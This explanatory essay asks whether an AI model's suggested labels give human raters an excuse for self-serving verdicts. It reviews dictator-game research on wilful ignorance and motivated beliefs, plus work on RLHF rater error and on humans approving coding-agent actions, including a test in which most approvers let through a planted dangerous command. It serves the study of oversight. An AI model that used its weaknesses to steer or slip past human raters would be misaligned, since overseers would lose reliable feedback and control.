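# Whether AI Suggested Answers Give Human Raters Moral Cover for Self-Serving Judgments

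## How AI suggested answers enter rating work, and what moral cover means

AI developers rely on people, called raters, to judge what their systems produce. Raters compare answers, attach labels, give grades and approve actions, and developers use their verdicts to train or check a system. Often a model has already proposed a label, score, ranking or verdict, called a *suggested answer*, and the rater accepts it or changes it. Researchers have mostly asked whether such suggestions make raters more or less accurate. A suggestion might also work as an excuse. A rater who stands to gain from one verdict might choose it more readily, and feel less guilty afterwards, because a machine proposed it first.

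No published experiment seems to have varied both an AI suggestion and a rater's personal stake in a real feedback task. Much of the evidence for and against moral cover therefore comes from related settings, such as laboratory games about sharing money.

### How human judgments train and check AI systems

The best-known use of raters is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a way of adjusting a language model after it has learned to predict text. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes four steps. First, raters rank several outputs by some criterion, such as harmfulness. Second, if several raters ranked the same outputs, developers combine their rankings, for instance by majority. Third, developers train a second model, the reward model, to score outputs in line with those rankings. Fourth, they adjust the language model to produce higher-scoring outputs. Some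 newer methods skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the rankings, but they also start from human judgments.

The Bradley-Terry model is the usual way to turn comparisons into scores. It gives each output a score *r* and sets the probability that a rater prefers output A to output B at 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)). If the scores are equal, each output has a 50% chance of being preferred, and if A leads by one point, it wins about 73% of the time. Training looks for the scores that best fit the recorded verdicts, and the formula doesn't include why a rater preferred A.

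That gap matters when raters err in the same direction. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, point out that independent errors in no particular direction tend to average out as labels accumulate. A shift that pushes most verdicts the same way does not average out, and the reward model can learn it as though it were quality. The paper is about raters under stress, and it offers a hypothesis and a plan for testing it, but no measurements yet. The same statistical argument would apply to self-interest. If everyone on a project earns more by accepting suggestions, collecting more labels from the same people will not remove the effect.

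Besides comparing items, raters may label a single item by putting it into a category, such as "toxic" or "accurate", or grade it by giving it a score. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) lists several ways developers depend on human judgments outside training: classifiers that screen text for harmful content, benchmarks that measure what a model can do, and red-teaming, in which people try to make a system behave badly.

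A newer job is approving the actions of an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks by running commands or editing files and stops to ask a person for permission. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of requests to run a single command but reject 39% of the plans it presents. Anthropic also gave 1,053 paid testers a coding session in which it had replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 of them (13.6%) refused it, while an automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. That check now replaces most permission requests by default on many of Anthropic's customer plans, and the agent goes back to asking a person when the check blocks it repeatedly.

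Automation has taken over part of this work, but people still do a good deal of it. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Sonnet 5 (June 2026) states that the company engages workers through outside platforms for preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing. The Nation (2025) printed one estimate, from a person who works with such raters, that Google may rely on as many as 12,000 contract workers for its AI. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) notes that, in current practice, even developers that train their models on AI verdicts may use people to train and evaluate the AI raters. In other cases, people only audit the AI's work. For *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026), a model labelled every research idea after two of the researchers had compared its output with their own judgment on ideas from a set of 150 papers.

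### The forms a suggestion takes

The simplest way for AI suggested answers to enter rating work is as proposed labels. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) asked crowd workers to tag excerpts from community conversations by theme, and varied how a model's proposed tags were displayed. One group read a list under the words "Suggested tags". Another read the same list with a note that it came from AI. A third group saw the proposed tags already highlighted in the form, where the raters' own answers would go. In *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025), two raters received text fragments that a model had already given yes-or-no emotion labels, and corrected the labels they disagreed with.

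A suggestion can also be a number. The model in *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* returned categories and scores, including one for boilerplate, and an auditor checking such a score starts from the model's number. In comparison work, the model can suggest a winner by marking one of two responses as better before the rater chooses.

A model can also give raters a written critique that points out flaws in the output under review. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a research plan from Google DeepMind, proposes using such critiques to strengthen raters, but warns that a rater whom the system has "spoon-fed" an answer with a persuasive explanation might defer every time.

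Not all help amounts to a suggested answer, and the experiments by Jain and colleagues make the line easy to see. Their raters had to decide whether sentences written by Google's Gemini model were factually accurate. An AI assistant searched the web, picked out quotations, reasoned about each claim, gave a verdict, and stated its confidence, for example "low (65%)". Across nine assisted conditions the researchers showed raters different combinations of these parts. The search results and quotations leave the verdict to the rater. Only when the assistant's verdict appears can the rater later point to it and claim to have followed the AI. (A critique sits in between. Even without a stated verdict, a page of objections makes it fairly clear which verdict the model favours.)

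The wording of a suggestion may matter too. A *recommendation* is advice on what to do, such as choosing B or approving an action, while a *prediction* is only a claim about what is likely to be true and leaves open what to do about it. Jain and colleagues told raters that their assistant's verdict was a predicted rating and could be wrong. An agent's request for permission is a borderline case. The agent proposes an action without giving a verdict on it, although asking to go ahead does suggest that the answer should be yes.

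### What a rater may stand to gain

A stake is anything a rater personally gains or loses by giving one verdict rather than another.

Money is the most obvious stake. A rater who earns a fixed sum per item makes more per hour by accepting suggestions than by checking them. Raters on an hourly wage also have a stake in saving time if they work against a clock. Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’*, published when Google's chatbot was Bard, quotes guidelines that told raters to grade some answers "based on your current knowledge or quick web search". One of the training examples concerned doses of a blood pressure drug.

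It is less certain that suggestions save time. In *Divide, Cache, Conquer*, raters took about 50% longer to label fragments when they couldn't see the model's labels, but there were only two raters and the set of fragments was small. Schroeder and colleagues, with 410 raters, found no saving. Unaided raters averaged 54 seconds per item, while the groups given GPT-4's suggestions averaged between 66 and 79. The assisted groups also had to answer an extra question about how useful the suggestions were, which may account for some of the difference. A suggestion saves time mainly when a rater accepts it without doing the rest of the work, and not every rater does that.

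Quality control gives raters a reputation to protect. Coyne mentions that developers may check raters against "gold" labels that the developers write themselves, and that they must decide whether to remove a rater who gives too many unexpected responses. A rater who suspects that the gold labels will match the model's suggestions can protect their place in the pool by agreeing with those suggestions, whatever they think of the item.

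The last kind of stake is a favoured group or opinion. A party supporter who labels comments for toxicity might want an insult to the other party to pass as harmless. Earlier research reviewed by Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk found that raters' beliefs and identities influence what they label as toxic. This is limited evidence of a stake, because having a stake means wanting a particular result, and people's politics can change how they see an insult without making them want one.

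A rater's self-interest need not favour the AI system. Outlook Business relays an allegation that contract raters for Google are training a system that could ultimately replace them. A rater who believes this might gain, or expect to gain, from marking the system down. A suggested answer of "correct" would not give that rater an excuse, because a suggestion can only serve as one if it favours the verdict the rater already has a reason to want.

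### Moral cover and its three audiences

*Moral cover* is anything that lowers the guilt or blame a person expects for a self-serving choice without changing the consequences of that choice. In rating work, a *self-serving judgment* is a verdict that benefits the rater and that the same rater would not have given without a stake in the outcome.

The phrase "without changing the consequences" in the definition separates cover from justification. If a suggestion carries real information that makes the verdict more likely to be right, the rater has a justification for following it rather than cover. The word "expects" matters because cover affects a person at the moment of choosing, so it depends on the guilt or blame the rater foresees. The rater may be wrong about this, and could accept a bad suggestion in the belief that nobody will mind, then find that the employer minds very much.

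An excuse also needs somebody to accept it, and there are three different audiences.

One use of moral cover is to ease the rater's own conscience. People generally like to think of themselves as fair and careful, so a rater who skips a check needs a way to justify it to themselves. "The system had already marked it correct" may be enough. The excuse can work even if nobody else hears it, and it can be weak, because it only has to withstand as much scrutiny as the rater chooses to give it.

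Raters find it harder to excuse themselves to onlookers, such as fellow raters, users who later rely on the answer, and anyone else who might think less of them. An AI suggestion works as an excuse only if onlookers know about it and find it understandable that the rater followed it. If nobody can trace a verdict to a person, the rater doesn't need an excuse for onlookers, but may still need one for their own conscience.

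An employer or a court looks at rules and records, and may ask what the instructions required, whether the software logged the suggestion, and who had the duty to check. An excuse can therefore fail even when everybody sympathises with the rater. If a contract requires the rater to verify each item independently, the suggestion is no defence, and the log that records it may also show that the rater spent four seconds on the page. Conversely, a rater who followed company procedure exactly may be safe from dismissal and still feel bad.

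Evidence about one audience is therefore not enough to draw conclusions about the others. For example, an experiment with anonymous participants can provide some evidence about conscience but very little about liability.

### One acceptance, several explanations

Suppose a rater who earns a fixed sum per item gets an answer to a factual question. The answer looks doubtful, but the software has already marked it "correct". Looking it up would take three minutes, but the rater accepts the mark, which takes one. At that rate, the rater could finish sixty items an hour instead of twenty and earn three times as much.

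The rater may be using the suggestion as an excuse. If so, the rater noticed the doubt and would have looked the answer up if time did not matter. The rater would also have looked it up, even when time mattered, if the field had been blank, because ticking "correct" on a doubtful answer with nothing to point to would have felt like cheating. Both conditions are necessary. The verdict depends on the time saved only if the first holds, and a rater who would have skipped the check anyway did not need the suggestion as an excuse.

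It could equally be an honest error. The rater sees the word "correct" before forming a view, so the answer looks better than it would have on a blank form. Psychologists call this pull of a first-seen answer *anchoring*. The rater sincerely concludes that the answer is right, and would reach the same verdict with unlimited paid time.

The rater may instead accept the AI's answer because they have good reason to trust the model. In the fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues, the AI's verdicts were right on 87.7% of the sentences, while individual unaided raters were right on 75.1%. A rater who knew those figures but nothing about the item at hand would do well to accept the AI's verdict. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was lowest, it was right only 60.5% of the time, while people were right 71.3% of the time. Trust that is reasonable across a whole batch can therefore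 be misplaced on the items that ought to make a rater stop, and a rater who never sees the model's confidence can judge only by how the answer looks.

The rater may also simply not care. A person who feels no guilt about skipping a check doesn't need cover, and would skip it to save two minutes with or without the AI's suggested mark. Real cases probably involve a mixture of motives, and raters may not know the proportions themselves. All of these cases look the same in the project's records, where each appears as one item marked "correct" and accepted after a minute.

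### How safety researchers frame human error

Irving and Askell (2019) were already worried that human judgments might spoil AI training. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, they argued that if developers teach a system human values by asking people many questions, the result depends on how well people answer, and only experiments on people can establish that. They gave several reasons to expect poor answers. People have cognitive biases and ethical ones, such as favouring their own group. They lack specialist knowledge, such as the medicine and law that a question about medical malpractice may need. Some questions require more computation than a person can manage. And where the right answer depends on a community's customs, asking people directly what others do may not reveal it.

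Irving and Askell wanted to have people play the machines' parts so that such experiments would not have to wait for better AI. Their main example was *debate*, a proposed training method in which two AI systems argue opposite sides and a human judge picks the winner. In one prototype, two people argued over whether a photograph showed a cat or a dog, and the judge, who could not see the photograph, could check only one pixel from each debater. Irving and Askell expected debate to amplify whatever the judge brought to it. If the judge was prejudiced and welcomed arguments that fed the prejudice, the debate could end up even more prejudiced. Such a judge resembles a person who welcomes a convenient answer, though the judge in their example gains nothing from the verdict except the comfort of agreeing with it.

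The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that studies risks from advanced AI, has since taken up the same programme. It published research questions as part of a scheme to fund outside projects, which UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* describes as work on risks from misaligned AI systems. One part of the agenda, UK AISI's *Cognitive Science*, has a heading for "systematic human error", which it attributes to idiosyncratic priors (starting assumptions that differ from person to person), limited attention, cognitive biases, reasoning flaws and moral blind spots. Based on that list, it proposes studying whether developers should give more weight to confident raters, whether raters judge better after discussion or with more time to reflect, and whether they ignore help from weaker AI systems or follow it slavishly.

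The agenda's list does not name self-interest, though "moral blind spots" could cover some of it and the list ends in "etc." None of the example studies changes what a rater gains from a verdict. The omission is a little surprising, because UK AISI calls the whole task "a mechanism design problem", and mechanism design is the branch of economics that designs rules for people who pursue their own interests.

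Related work has the same emphasis. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues ask what human feedback measures in *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, a workshop proposal from researchers at UK AISI and several universities. The distortions they name are anchoring, the influence of irrelevant alternatives, and the habit of stopping a search at the first acceptable option. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) consider people who must decide whether the next model is safe to deploy, based on research done largely by AI. They expect these reviewers to face pressure to get through large volumes of work quickly. This pressure gives reviewers a stake in saving time, but the paper's concern is that they will miss mistakes. It does not discuss whether a tired reviewer might also be glad of a favourable assessment.

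There are three competing explanations of how a suggested answer affects a rater with something to gain. The first is that raters feel less to blame, or expect less blame, for choosing the verdict that benefits them when the AI has suggested it. The second is that suggestions only mislead raters, who anchor on them, accept them to save effort, or defer to a source that seems competent. This would happen just as much if the raters had no stake. The third is that suggestions relieve people of hard choices whether or not they gain, so a rater may let the AI decide just to avoid making an uncomfortable judgment.

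## Evidence that people avoid learning whom they harm

People often decline free information about how their choices affect others, and then choose more selfishly than people who have that information. Researchers call this *wilful ignorance*. If avoiding information eases people's consciences, a model's "correct" label may give raters the same moral cover for not checking an item.

### A free click that many people don't make

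Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Xi Kuang published the best-known experiment on wilful ignorance in 2007. They used a *dictator game*, in which one person decides how to split money with a passive recipient. In the baseline version, option A paid the dictator $6 and the recipient $1, while option B paid each of them $5, so the dictator's extra dollar cost the recipient $4. *Four Types of Moral Wriggle Room* (Spiekermann, 2013) reports that 74% of dictators chose the even split, although they played only once and never learned who the recipient was.

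Other dictators saw only their own payoffs. They knew that one of two sets of payments applied, each with a probability of one half:

| Option | If interests conflict (dictator / recipient) | If interests agree (dictator / recipient) |
|---|---|---|
| A | $6 / $1 | $6 / $5 |
| B | $5 / $5 | $5 / $1 |

In a dictator game, option A always paid the dictator a dollar more than the alternative. The dictator didn't know whether A hurt the recipient, but could find out for free by clicking a button. Of these dictators, 44% never clicked, and 86% of that group chose A. Among those who clicked and learned that A hurt the recipient, only 25% chose it. Larson and Capra (2009), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, report that across the games in which interests conflicted, 37% of dictators chose fairly when the payoffs started out hidden, half the rate in the baseline, where the payoffs were visible.

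This is hard to explain if people care only about who ends up with what. Let u(x, y) be the value a dictator places on getting x dollars while the recipient gets y, and suppose the dictator would choose B in the baseline. After looking, this person would pick B if interests conflict and A if they agree, for an average value of ½u(5, 5) + ½u(6, 5). Taking A without looking has an average value of ½u(6, 1) + ½u(6, 5). Looking is therefore better by ½[u(5, 5) − u(6, 1)], which is positive for everyone who prefers the even split. Taking B without looking is also worse than looking, because half the time it leaves the dictator with one dollar less and the recipient with four dollars less. Only someone who would take the $6 regardless gains nothing from looking. In the baseline, 26% of dictators took the $6, yet 44% of those who could click to look did not.

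Dana, Weber and Kuang concluded that many people have an "illusory preference for fairness". These people act fairly when the situation is clear, because they dislike appearing unfair to themselves or others, but act selfishly when uncertainty or ambiguity lets them do so and still think themselves fair. Dana, Weber and Kuang call this excuse *moral wiggle room*.

Larson and Capra pointed out, however, that clicking to reveal the recipient's payoffs takes a little effort and delays the payment, and that people tend to judge harmful inaction less harshly than harmful action. In their version, dictators opened either a folder that revealed the recipient's payoffs or one that didn't, so looking and not looking took the same effort. Neither the recipients nor the experimenters could tell who had chosen what. Even so, 53% opened the folder that didn't reveal the payoffs, and all of them chose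 A. When interests conflicted, fair choices fell from 78% in the baseline to 22%. These percentages are rough because the study had only 54 students, 27 of them dictators, across all versions, but they suggest that laziness is unlikely to explain the whole effect.

In Larson and Capra's experiment, 60% of the dictators who looked and found a conflict still took the selfish option. Larson and Capra suggest that these dictators felt less guilty because the recipient couldn't be sure they had looked, and so might think they hadn't known about the conflict.

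### Sharing the choice, or letting a computer make it

Dana, Weber and Kuang also tested two other excuses, and both look more like a suggested answer than a hidden payoff does.

*Reciprocity under moral wiggle room* (Regner, 2016) describes an earlier experiment in which two dictators shared responsibility for the outcome. Each chose between an even split and a selfish one. If either chose the even split, everyone received equal payoffs, and the recipient ended up with $1 only if both chose selfishly. A dictator who cares about the outcome has no reason to be more selfish here than when deciding alone, because one's own choice changes nothing if the other dictator chooses fairly and decides the outcome, as in the baseline, if the other chooses selfishly. Yet 65% chose selfishly, compared with 26% of dictators who decided alone. Regner's own replication used small groups but found a difference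 in the same direction, with 12 of 20 dictators choosing selfishly when they shared the decision and 5 of 15 when they didn't.

Work with suggested answers has a similar structure, since a wrong label enters the data only if the model proposes it and the rater accepts it. But a dictator doesn't know what the other dictator has done and can hope that the other prevented the harm, while a rater sees the model's proposal before deciding. A rater who knows the proposal is wrong also knows that accepting it will put a wrong label in the data. The comparison fits better when the rater hasn't checked the proposal and can still hope it is right.

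In *What's moral wiggle room?*, Fahrenwaldt, tho Pesch and colleagues (2024) doubt that the two-dictator version belongs with the others. A recipient who gets $1 can work out that both dictators chose selfishly, so what they did is not uncertain. Fahrenwaldt and colleagues attribute the extra selfishness to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency to feel less responsible when other people could also have acted. This matters for raters because diffusion of responsibility could still excuse them when everyone can see who proposed the answer and who accepted it.

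The other excuse was plausible deniability. *Resisting Moral Wiggle Room* (van der Weele, Kulisa and colleagues, 2010) describes the setup. If the dictator was too slow, a computer chose between the fair and unfair splits at random, so the recipient couldn't tell which of them had decided. The cutoff came after about four seconds, which was ample time to choose, but the computer still cut off 7 of the 29 dictators (24%). Of the 22 who did choose, 12 (55%) took the selfish option, compared with 26% in the baseline.

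The 12 who chose selfishly may have done so because the recipient could not tell whether they or the computer had chosen. The 7 who ran out of time may have been protecting their self-image, since waiting gave them an even chance of the extra dollar without having to choose it. A rater who leaves a model's answer unchanged is in a somewhat similar position to the people who waited, although the computer in the game chose at random and nobody could have mistaken its choice for advice.

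The evidence that these excuses work is less clear when people owe each other something. Van der Weele and colleagues gave 256 people games in which a first player could trust a second player with money, or take money from them, and the second player could respond in kind. Adding the computer cutoff made no detectable difference, and the computer made only 2 of 256 decisions. Regner used a simpler trust game and found that excuses did make a difference. Only 1 of 16 trusted players chose selfishly without an excuse, while between 37.5% and 45% did so in three versions that offered one. Regner explains the conflict by noting that 62.5% of the trusted players in the earlier study were already selfish without an excuse, so there were few others whose choices an excuse could change.

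Regner's players then swapped roles for a second round, in which the excuses no longer had a statistically significant effect. Regner cautions that the first round may have influenced the second, but also suggests that excuses may lose their effect with repetition. That would matter a lot for rating work, where one person may make hundreds of judgments in a week.

### How common it is, and why people do it

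With groups this small, any single result could be due to chance. *Ignorance by choice* (Vu, Soraperra and colleagues, 2023), the first meta-analysis of wilful ignorance, pooled 33,603 decisions by 6,531 participants. On average, 40% avoided easily available information about how their actions affected others, and altruistic choices were 15.6 percentage points less common when participants could avoid the information than when experimenters provided it. The original experiment found a similar rate of ignorance but a larger effect, with fair choices falling by 37 percentage points.

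People may decline to look for at least three reasons. Some are selfish and would take the money whatever they learned. Some aren't paying attention or don't follow the instructions. The third group, the only one that uses ignorance as an excuse, would rather not know because they would then feel obliged to be generous.

Two comparisons help to separate these motives. Hiding the information reduced generosity by 15.6 points, which counts against everyone who stayed ignorant being simply selfish, because selfish people would have made the same choice with the information. Medical Xpress (2023) reports that people who chose to learn the consequences were 7 percentage points more likely to be generous than people who got the information automatically. If inattention were the only reason for staying ignorant, the people who looked would be an ordinary cross-section and no more generous. Vu and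 colleagues describe their evidence as consistent with people seeking excuses to keep a positive self-image. That wording seems about right, because a mixture of selfish and inattentive people, with no excuse-seekers, could also produce both results.

Other experiments make that mixture less plausible. *Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions* (Grossman and Hua, 2025) reviews studies in which people stayed ignorant even though it cost them money, which is hard to explain by selfishness. The review also notes that people readily look when ignorance no longer serves as an excuse for selfishness, whereas an inattentive person would miss the button in either case.

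There is also some evidence from outside the laboratory. *Willful Ignorance and Moral Behavior*, by Epperson and Gerster, found that wilful ignorance about farming practices increased consumption of intensively farmed meat, both in an experiment and in university canteens. People who preferred to avoid the information responded particularly strongly when they received it, as one would expect if they avoided it because it would move them rather than because they didn't care. But their response vanished within two weeks, so any obligation they felt was short-lived.

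### Inattention, missing effects and sincere beliefs

Not everyone who leaves the button unclicked is looking for an excuse. Grossman and Hua accept that inattention, limited working memory or short-sighted reasoning may explain a sizable part of the ignorance. The original data also suggest some confusion. Larson and Capra's breakdown shows that, among the dictators who clicked and learned that A was better for both players, 10% still picked B. That choice cost them a dollar and the recipient four dollars, so neither greed nor fairness explains it.

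The rate of ignorance also varies widely between studies. Grossman and Hua obtained figures for 14 published articles that used the hidden-payoff game. Between 16% and 73% of people stayed ignorant, with a median of 44%, and the overall total was 1,492 of 3,332 participants. Some of the variation is easy to understand. People look more often when information costs little or when fairness costs them less, and less often under time pressure or when the selfish choice is unlikely to hurt anybody. Other differences are puzzling. Researchers found no effect in some Norwegian samples, in some donation settings and in some games built on trust, and in one study, asking people what they believed about others sharply reduced ignorance. Small changes in wording, default settings and screen layout can also matter. Neither 40% nor any other single figure should therefore be applied to raters. The more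 general finding, that a substantial minority of people avoid such information in many settings, though not all, does carry over.

Spiekermann and Weiss (2016) raise a deeper objection in *Objective and Subjective Compliance*. They argue that people who stay ignorant may sincerely believe that fairness requires less of them when they don't know the facts, so they need not be deceiving themselves or hiding anything.

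In Spiekermann and Weiss's model, a dictator who keeps y dollars gets v(y) − f(|y − φ|), where v is the value of the money, φ is the amount the dictator thinks it fair to keep, and f is the discomfort of departing from that amount. For an "objective" norm complier, φ depends on the facts, so more information helps them make the right choice. For a "subjective" norm complier, φ depends on what they believe. Such a person might follow the rule "don't take the extra dollar if you are nearly certain that it hurts the other player". If the odds of harm are even, the rule permits taking the dollar. Clicking the button to find out could only remove that permission, so a perfectly honest follower of the rule would not click it.

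The model also predicts that subjective compliers should seek out information that could lower their obligations and avoid only information that could raise them, which a simple taste for ignorance does not predict. Spiekermann and Weiss tested this with 48 dictators, who decided how much of €20 to give to a recipient who had done well or badly in a quiz. Each dictator first committed to one amount for a high performer and another for a low performer. If the dictator remained uncertain, the recipient would get the average of the two. The dictators learned only after committing that they could open envelopes. A silver envelope could reveal only that the recipient was a low performer, and a gold one only that the recipient was a high performer.

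Of the 30 dictators who had committed to giving high performers more (excluding one who reported mixing up the choices), 43.3% opened only a silver envelope, three times as many as opened only a gold one, and 30% opened both. Most dictators who had promised everyone the same amount, and so had no financial stake in the answer, opened both. One participant said that choosing only silver allowed a larger payoff without a bad conscience.

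This is good evidence that people select information by what it might cost them, but weaker evidence that they sincerely hold the lenient rule. The experimenters fixed what dictators would give under uncertainty, and Spiekermann and Weiss say the design does not test how common such rules are. A person who wanted to keep more money and had already made a binding promise would also have opened the silver envelope.

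A rule that requires less of people who haven't looked still gives them moral cover, whether or not they are fooling themselves, because it lowers the guilt they expect and leaves the recipient no better off. The dispute matters more for deciding what to do about moral cover. If raters sincerely think that their duty ends with a plausible suggestion, an employer could tell them that it doesn't. Spiekermann and Weiss similarly recommend norms that require people to gather whatever information they can with reasonable effort, or that require more of them while they remain uncertain.

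Fahrenwaldt and colleagues argue for separating three possible mechanisms: anticipated guilt, anticipated damage to one's image in other people's eyes, and a changed view of what social norms require. They criticize the original paper for discussing excuses and norms interchangeably. A rater could experience any of the three without the others. For example, a rater who knows that the rules require a check might skip it because nobody would think badly of them for trusting the software.

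### From an unopened table to an unchecked answer

A rater who accepts a suggestion without examining the item resembles a dictator who doesn't click the button. Both could find out whether the convenient choice does harm, but choose without checking. However, the dictator who doesn't click learns nothing, so the odds of harm stay at one half, while a suggestion from a model that is usually right changes the odds for the rater.

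This weakens the argument that a fair-minded person would always look. Let q be the chance that the suggestion is right, h the harm done by a wrong verdict, and c the burden of a check that would catch any error. Someone who gives full weight to both the harm and the burden should check only if (1 − q)h is greater than c. In the dictator game, q was one half and c was almost zero, so anyone who would choose fairly in the baseline had a reason to look. In rating work, q can be much higher, as it was in the fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues, and a proper check can take minutes. A conscientious rater might therefore leave many verdicts unchecked without needing an excuse.

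The number of suggestions accepted without checking therefore can't show how many raters are looking for cover, whereas unclicked buttons gave Dana, Weber and Kuang a reason to suspect that motive. Stronger evidence would be a pattern like the one with the silver envelopes, with raters checking suggestions that go against their interests but not equally reliable ones that benefit them.

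## Evidence that people adopt convenient beliefs

Dictators in the hidden-payoff games could stay in doubt by not clicking the button that revealed the answer. Raters have less room for this, since the item they are judging is on the screen. But people can read all the evidence and still reach the conclusion that benefits them. A *motivated belief* is one that a person holds partly because it suits them. *Motivated Memory in Economics* (Amelio and Zimmermann, 2023) contrasts such beliefs with those that come from striving for accuracy, and notes that motivated beliefs can make immoral behaviour easier. A rater who believes the profitable verdict is also the right one expects no guilt for giving it, although a wrong verdict does as much harm as it would if the rater knew it was wrong.

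This evidence is closer to rating work than the sharing games are, because raters produce judgments. One of the oldest studies used a kind of labelling task. *Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997) describes a study published in 1954, in which Hastorf and Cantril asked Princeton and Dartmouth students to watch a bad-tempered football game between their schools and count the infractions. Students from each school counted more infractions by the opposing team than that team's own supporters did.

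### Learning one's side before or after the evidence

Football fans choose their teams, so their counts can't show whether having a side changes what people see. Babcock, Loewenstein and two colleagues avoided this problem in 1995 by assigning sides at random. Pairs of students played the plaintiff and the defendant in a $100,000 dispute over a motorcycle accident. Both read the same case file and had half an hour to settle, while legal fees mounted. If they didn't settle, the plaintiff received the amount a real judge had already awarded after reading the same file.

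Before bargaining, the students privately guessed the judge's award and could earn a reward for accuracy. In these experiments, plaintiffs' guesses averaged almost twice as high as defendants'. Nobody gained by inflating a guess, so the students seem to have believed what they wrote.

The 1995 experiment also varied when people learned their roles. Babcock and Loewenstein (1997) report in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* that 28% of pairs failed to settle when they knew their roles before reading the file, but only 6% when they learned them afterwards. Both groups knew their side by the time they bargained, so if wanting to win had only made people bargain harder, the order would not have mattered. Babcock and Loewenstein conclude that the bias comes from evaluating information selectively, which is easier for someone who already knows which facts help their side.

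A later experiment with 49 pairs of business students supports that reading. Half the pairs had to list the weaknesses in their own case before negotiating. Of these pairs, 4% failed to settle, compared with 35% of the others, and the average gap between the two sides' guesses fell from $21,783 to $4,676. In earlier work, telling people about the bias had no effect. They expected their opponents to be biased but thought they themselves were immune.

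The evidence on timing has since weakened. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the comparison in a computer laboratory. Pairs who knew their roles first again settled less often, but the effect was much smaller, and a Bayesian analysis of the new data favoured the hypothesis of no effect. Hippel and Hoeppner still call their replication successful, partly because the way people weighed the legal arguments accounted for the whole difference they found. That verdict is generous, because explaining how the effect works is less valuable when the effect may be close to zero.

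Self-interest may not be the cause of these biases. Spamann (2024) prefers the term "role-induced bias" to "self-serving bias" or "motivated reasoning". Engel and Glockner (2014), in *Role Induced Bias in Court*, describe an experiment by Simon and colleagues in which people were assigned roles, read evidence and gave their own verdicts. They knew that the judge had already decided the case, so their verdicts could not affect it, but their roles still biased their verdicts. Similarly, a rater who identifies with the company that built the model could lean towards the model's answers without gaining anything, in which case the judgment would be biased but not self-serving.

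### Changing the standard of fairness

People can also accept the facts and adjust the standard they apply to them. Spiekermann describes an experiment, published by James Konow in 2000, in which participants worked in pairs and each folded ten letters and stuffed them into envelopes. Konow credited one member of the pair, the dictator, with 55 to 75 cents per letter and the other, the recipient, with 25 to 45 cents, and told them that the difference was arbitrary. The dictator then divided their joint earnings. Equal work was a reason to split the money equally, but the unequal credits gave dictators a pretext for taking more, and they kept 59% on average.

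To test whether this was plain greed, Konow gave the dictators an unexpected second task, dividing money between two strangers who had received the same unequal credits. The dictators had nothing to gain this time, yet on average they gave more to the stranger with the higher credit. Of the dictators whose choices fitted either greed or a changed standard of fairness, 39% showed this bias. People in a control group, who had never divided money for themselves, split it equally between the strangers. Some dictators seem to have persuaded themselves that the arbitrary credits counted.

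Spiekermann accepts that dictators may instead have identified with the stranger in their old position. The dictators may also have wanted to look consistent, which would not require a change of belief. The result does not always appear. In *From ideals to deals*, an experiment on bargaining and arbitration, people who had first negotiated from unequal positions did not carry that inequality over when they later divided money for others.

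If Konow's result holds for raters, a rater who passes doubtful answers to save time may come to hold a looser idea of what "correct" means, and then apply it to items where passing the answer saves no time. Comparing the same rater's verdicts with and without this incentive would then understate its effect.

People also form convenient beliefs about what others will accept. Spiekermann reports a study by Bicchieri and Chavez in which a proposer could split $10 equally, keep $8, or let a coin decide between those two splits. The responder could then accept or reject the result. Proposers stood to gain from the coin toss, and 81% of them called it fair, compared with 51% of responders. Proposers also guessed that 76% of responders would think it fair, while responders guessed 46%. Raters might similarly overestimate how many people would think it reasonable to accept a model's label without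 reading the item.

People can also justify a selfish choice by thinking badly of the person it harms. *Conveniently Upset* (Di Tella, Perez-Truglia and colleagues, 2015) describes a game in which one player could take tokens from another. The other player could accept a side payment, in effect a bribe, in return for a low price on everybody's tokens. Some takers could take at most two tokens and others up to eight, and neither group knew that the limit varied. Those who could take more did so, and they were also more likely to believe that their partner would accept the bribe. The limit was unrelated to the partner's honesty, so the opportunity to take more seems to have changed the belief.

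However, Ging-Jehli, Schneider and Weber (2020), in *On self-serving strategic beliefs*, did not find the same cynicism in a related game. Players who could justify taking money by expecting an opponent to harm them were no more suspicious than neutral observers. Convenient beliefs about other people's intentions may therefore be less common than convenient beliefs about fairness, or may depend more on the details of the game.

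### Risk and mistakes as excuses

Unlike these experiments, *Excusing Selfishness in Charitable Giving* (Exley, 2016) measures how much weight people give the same doubt when they gain nothing from it. Exley first found how much money for a charity each participant valued as much as $10 for themselves. She then offered lotteries with some chance of paying either the $10 to the participant or the equivalent amount to the charity, and measured what sure payment participants considered equally good.

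In Exley's study, participants reacted to risk in much the same way whether a choice involved only the charity's money or only their own. This changed when they had to choose between money for the charity and money for themselves. If the alternative to a risky donation was sure money for themselves, they marked the donation down heavily for its risk. If the alternative to a sure donation was a gamble for themselves, they minded the risk less than when only their own money was involved. A general dislike of risk cannot explain both changes, and neither can simple selfishness, because Exley had already accounted for how much each participant valued the charity's money. Participants gave risk more weight when they wanted a reason not to give.

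People can also use mistakes as an excuse for self-serving choices and beliefs. *Motivated Errors* (Exley and Kessler, 2024) reports three sets of experiments, with thousands of participants, that tested whether people make more errors when the errors benefit them. In an earlier version of the paper, with nearly 3,200 participants, people with a reason to be selfish got simple sums wrong, and people with a reason to think well of their own ability changed their opinions after signals that contained no information. Without those motives, participants made far fewer errors or none. Cognitive limitations alone can't explain the difference, because they would make the arithmetic equally hard whoever benefited from the answer.

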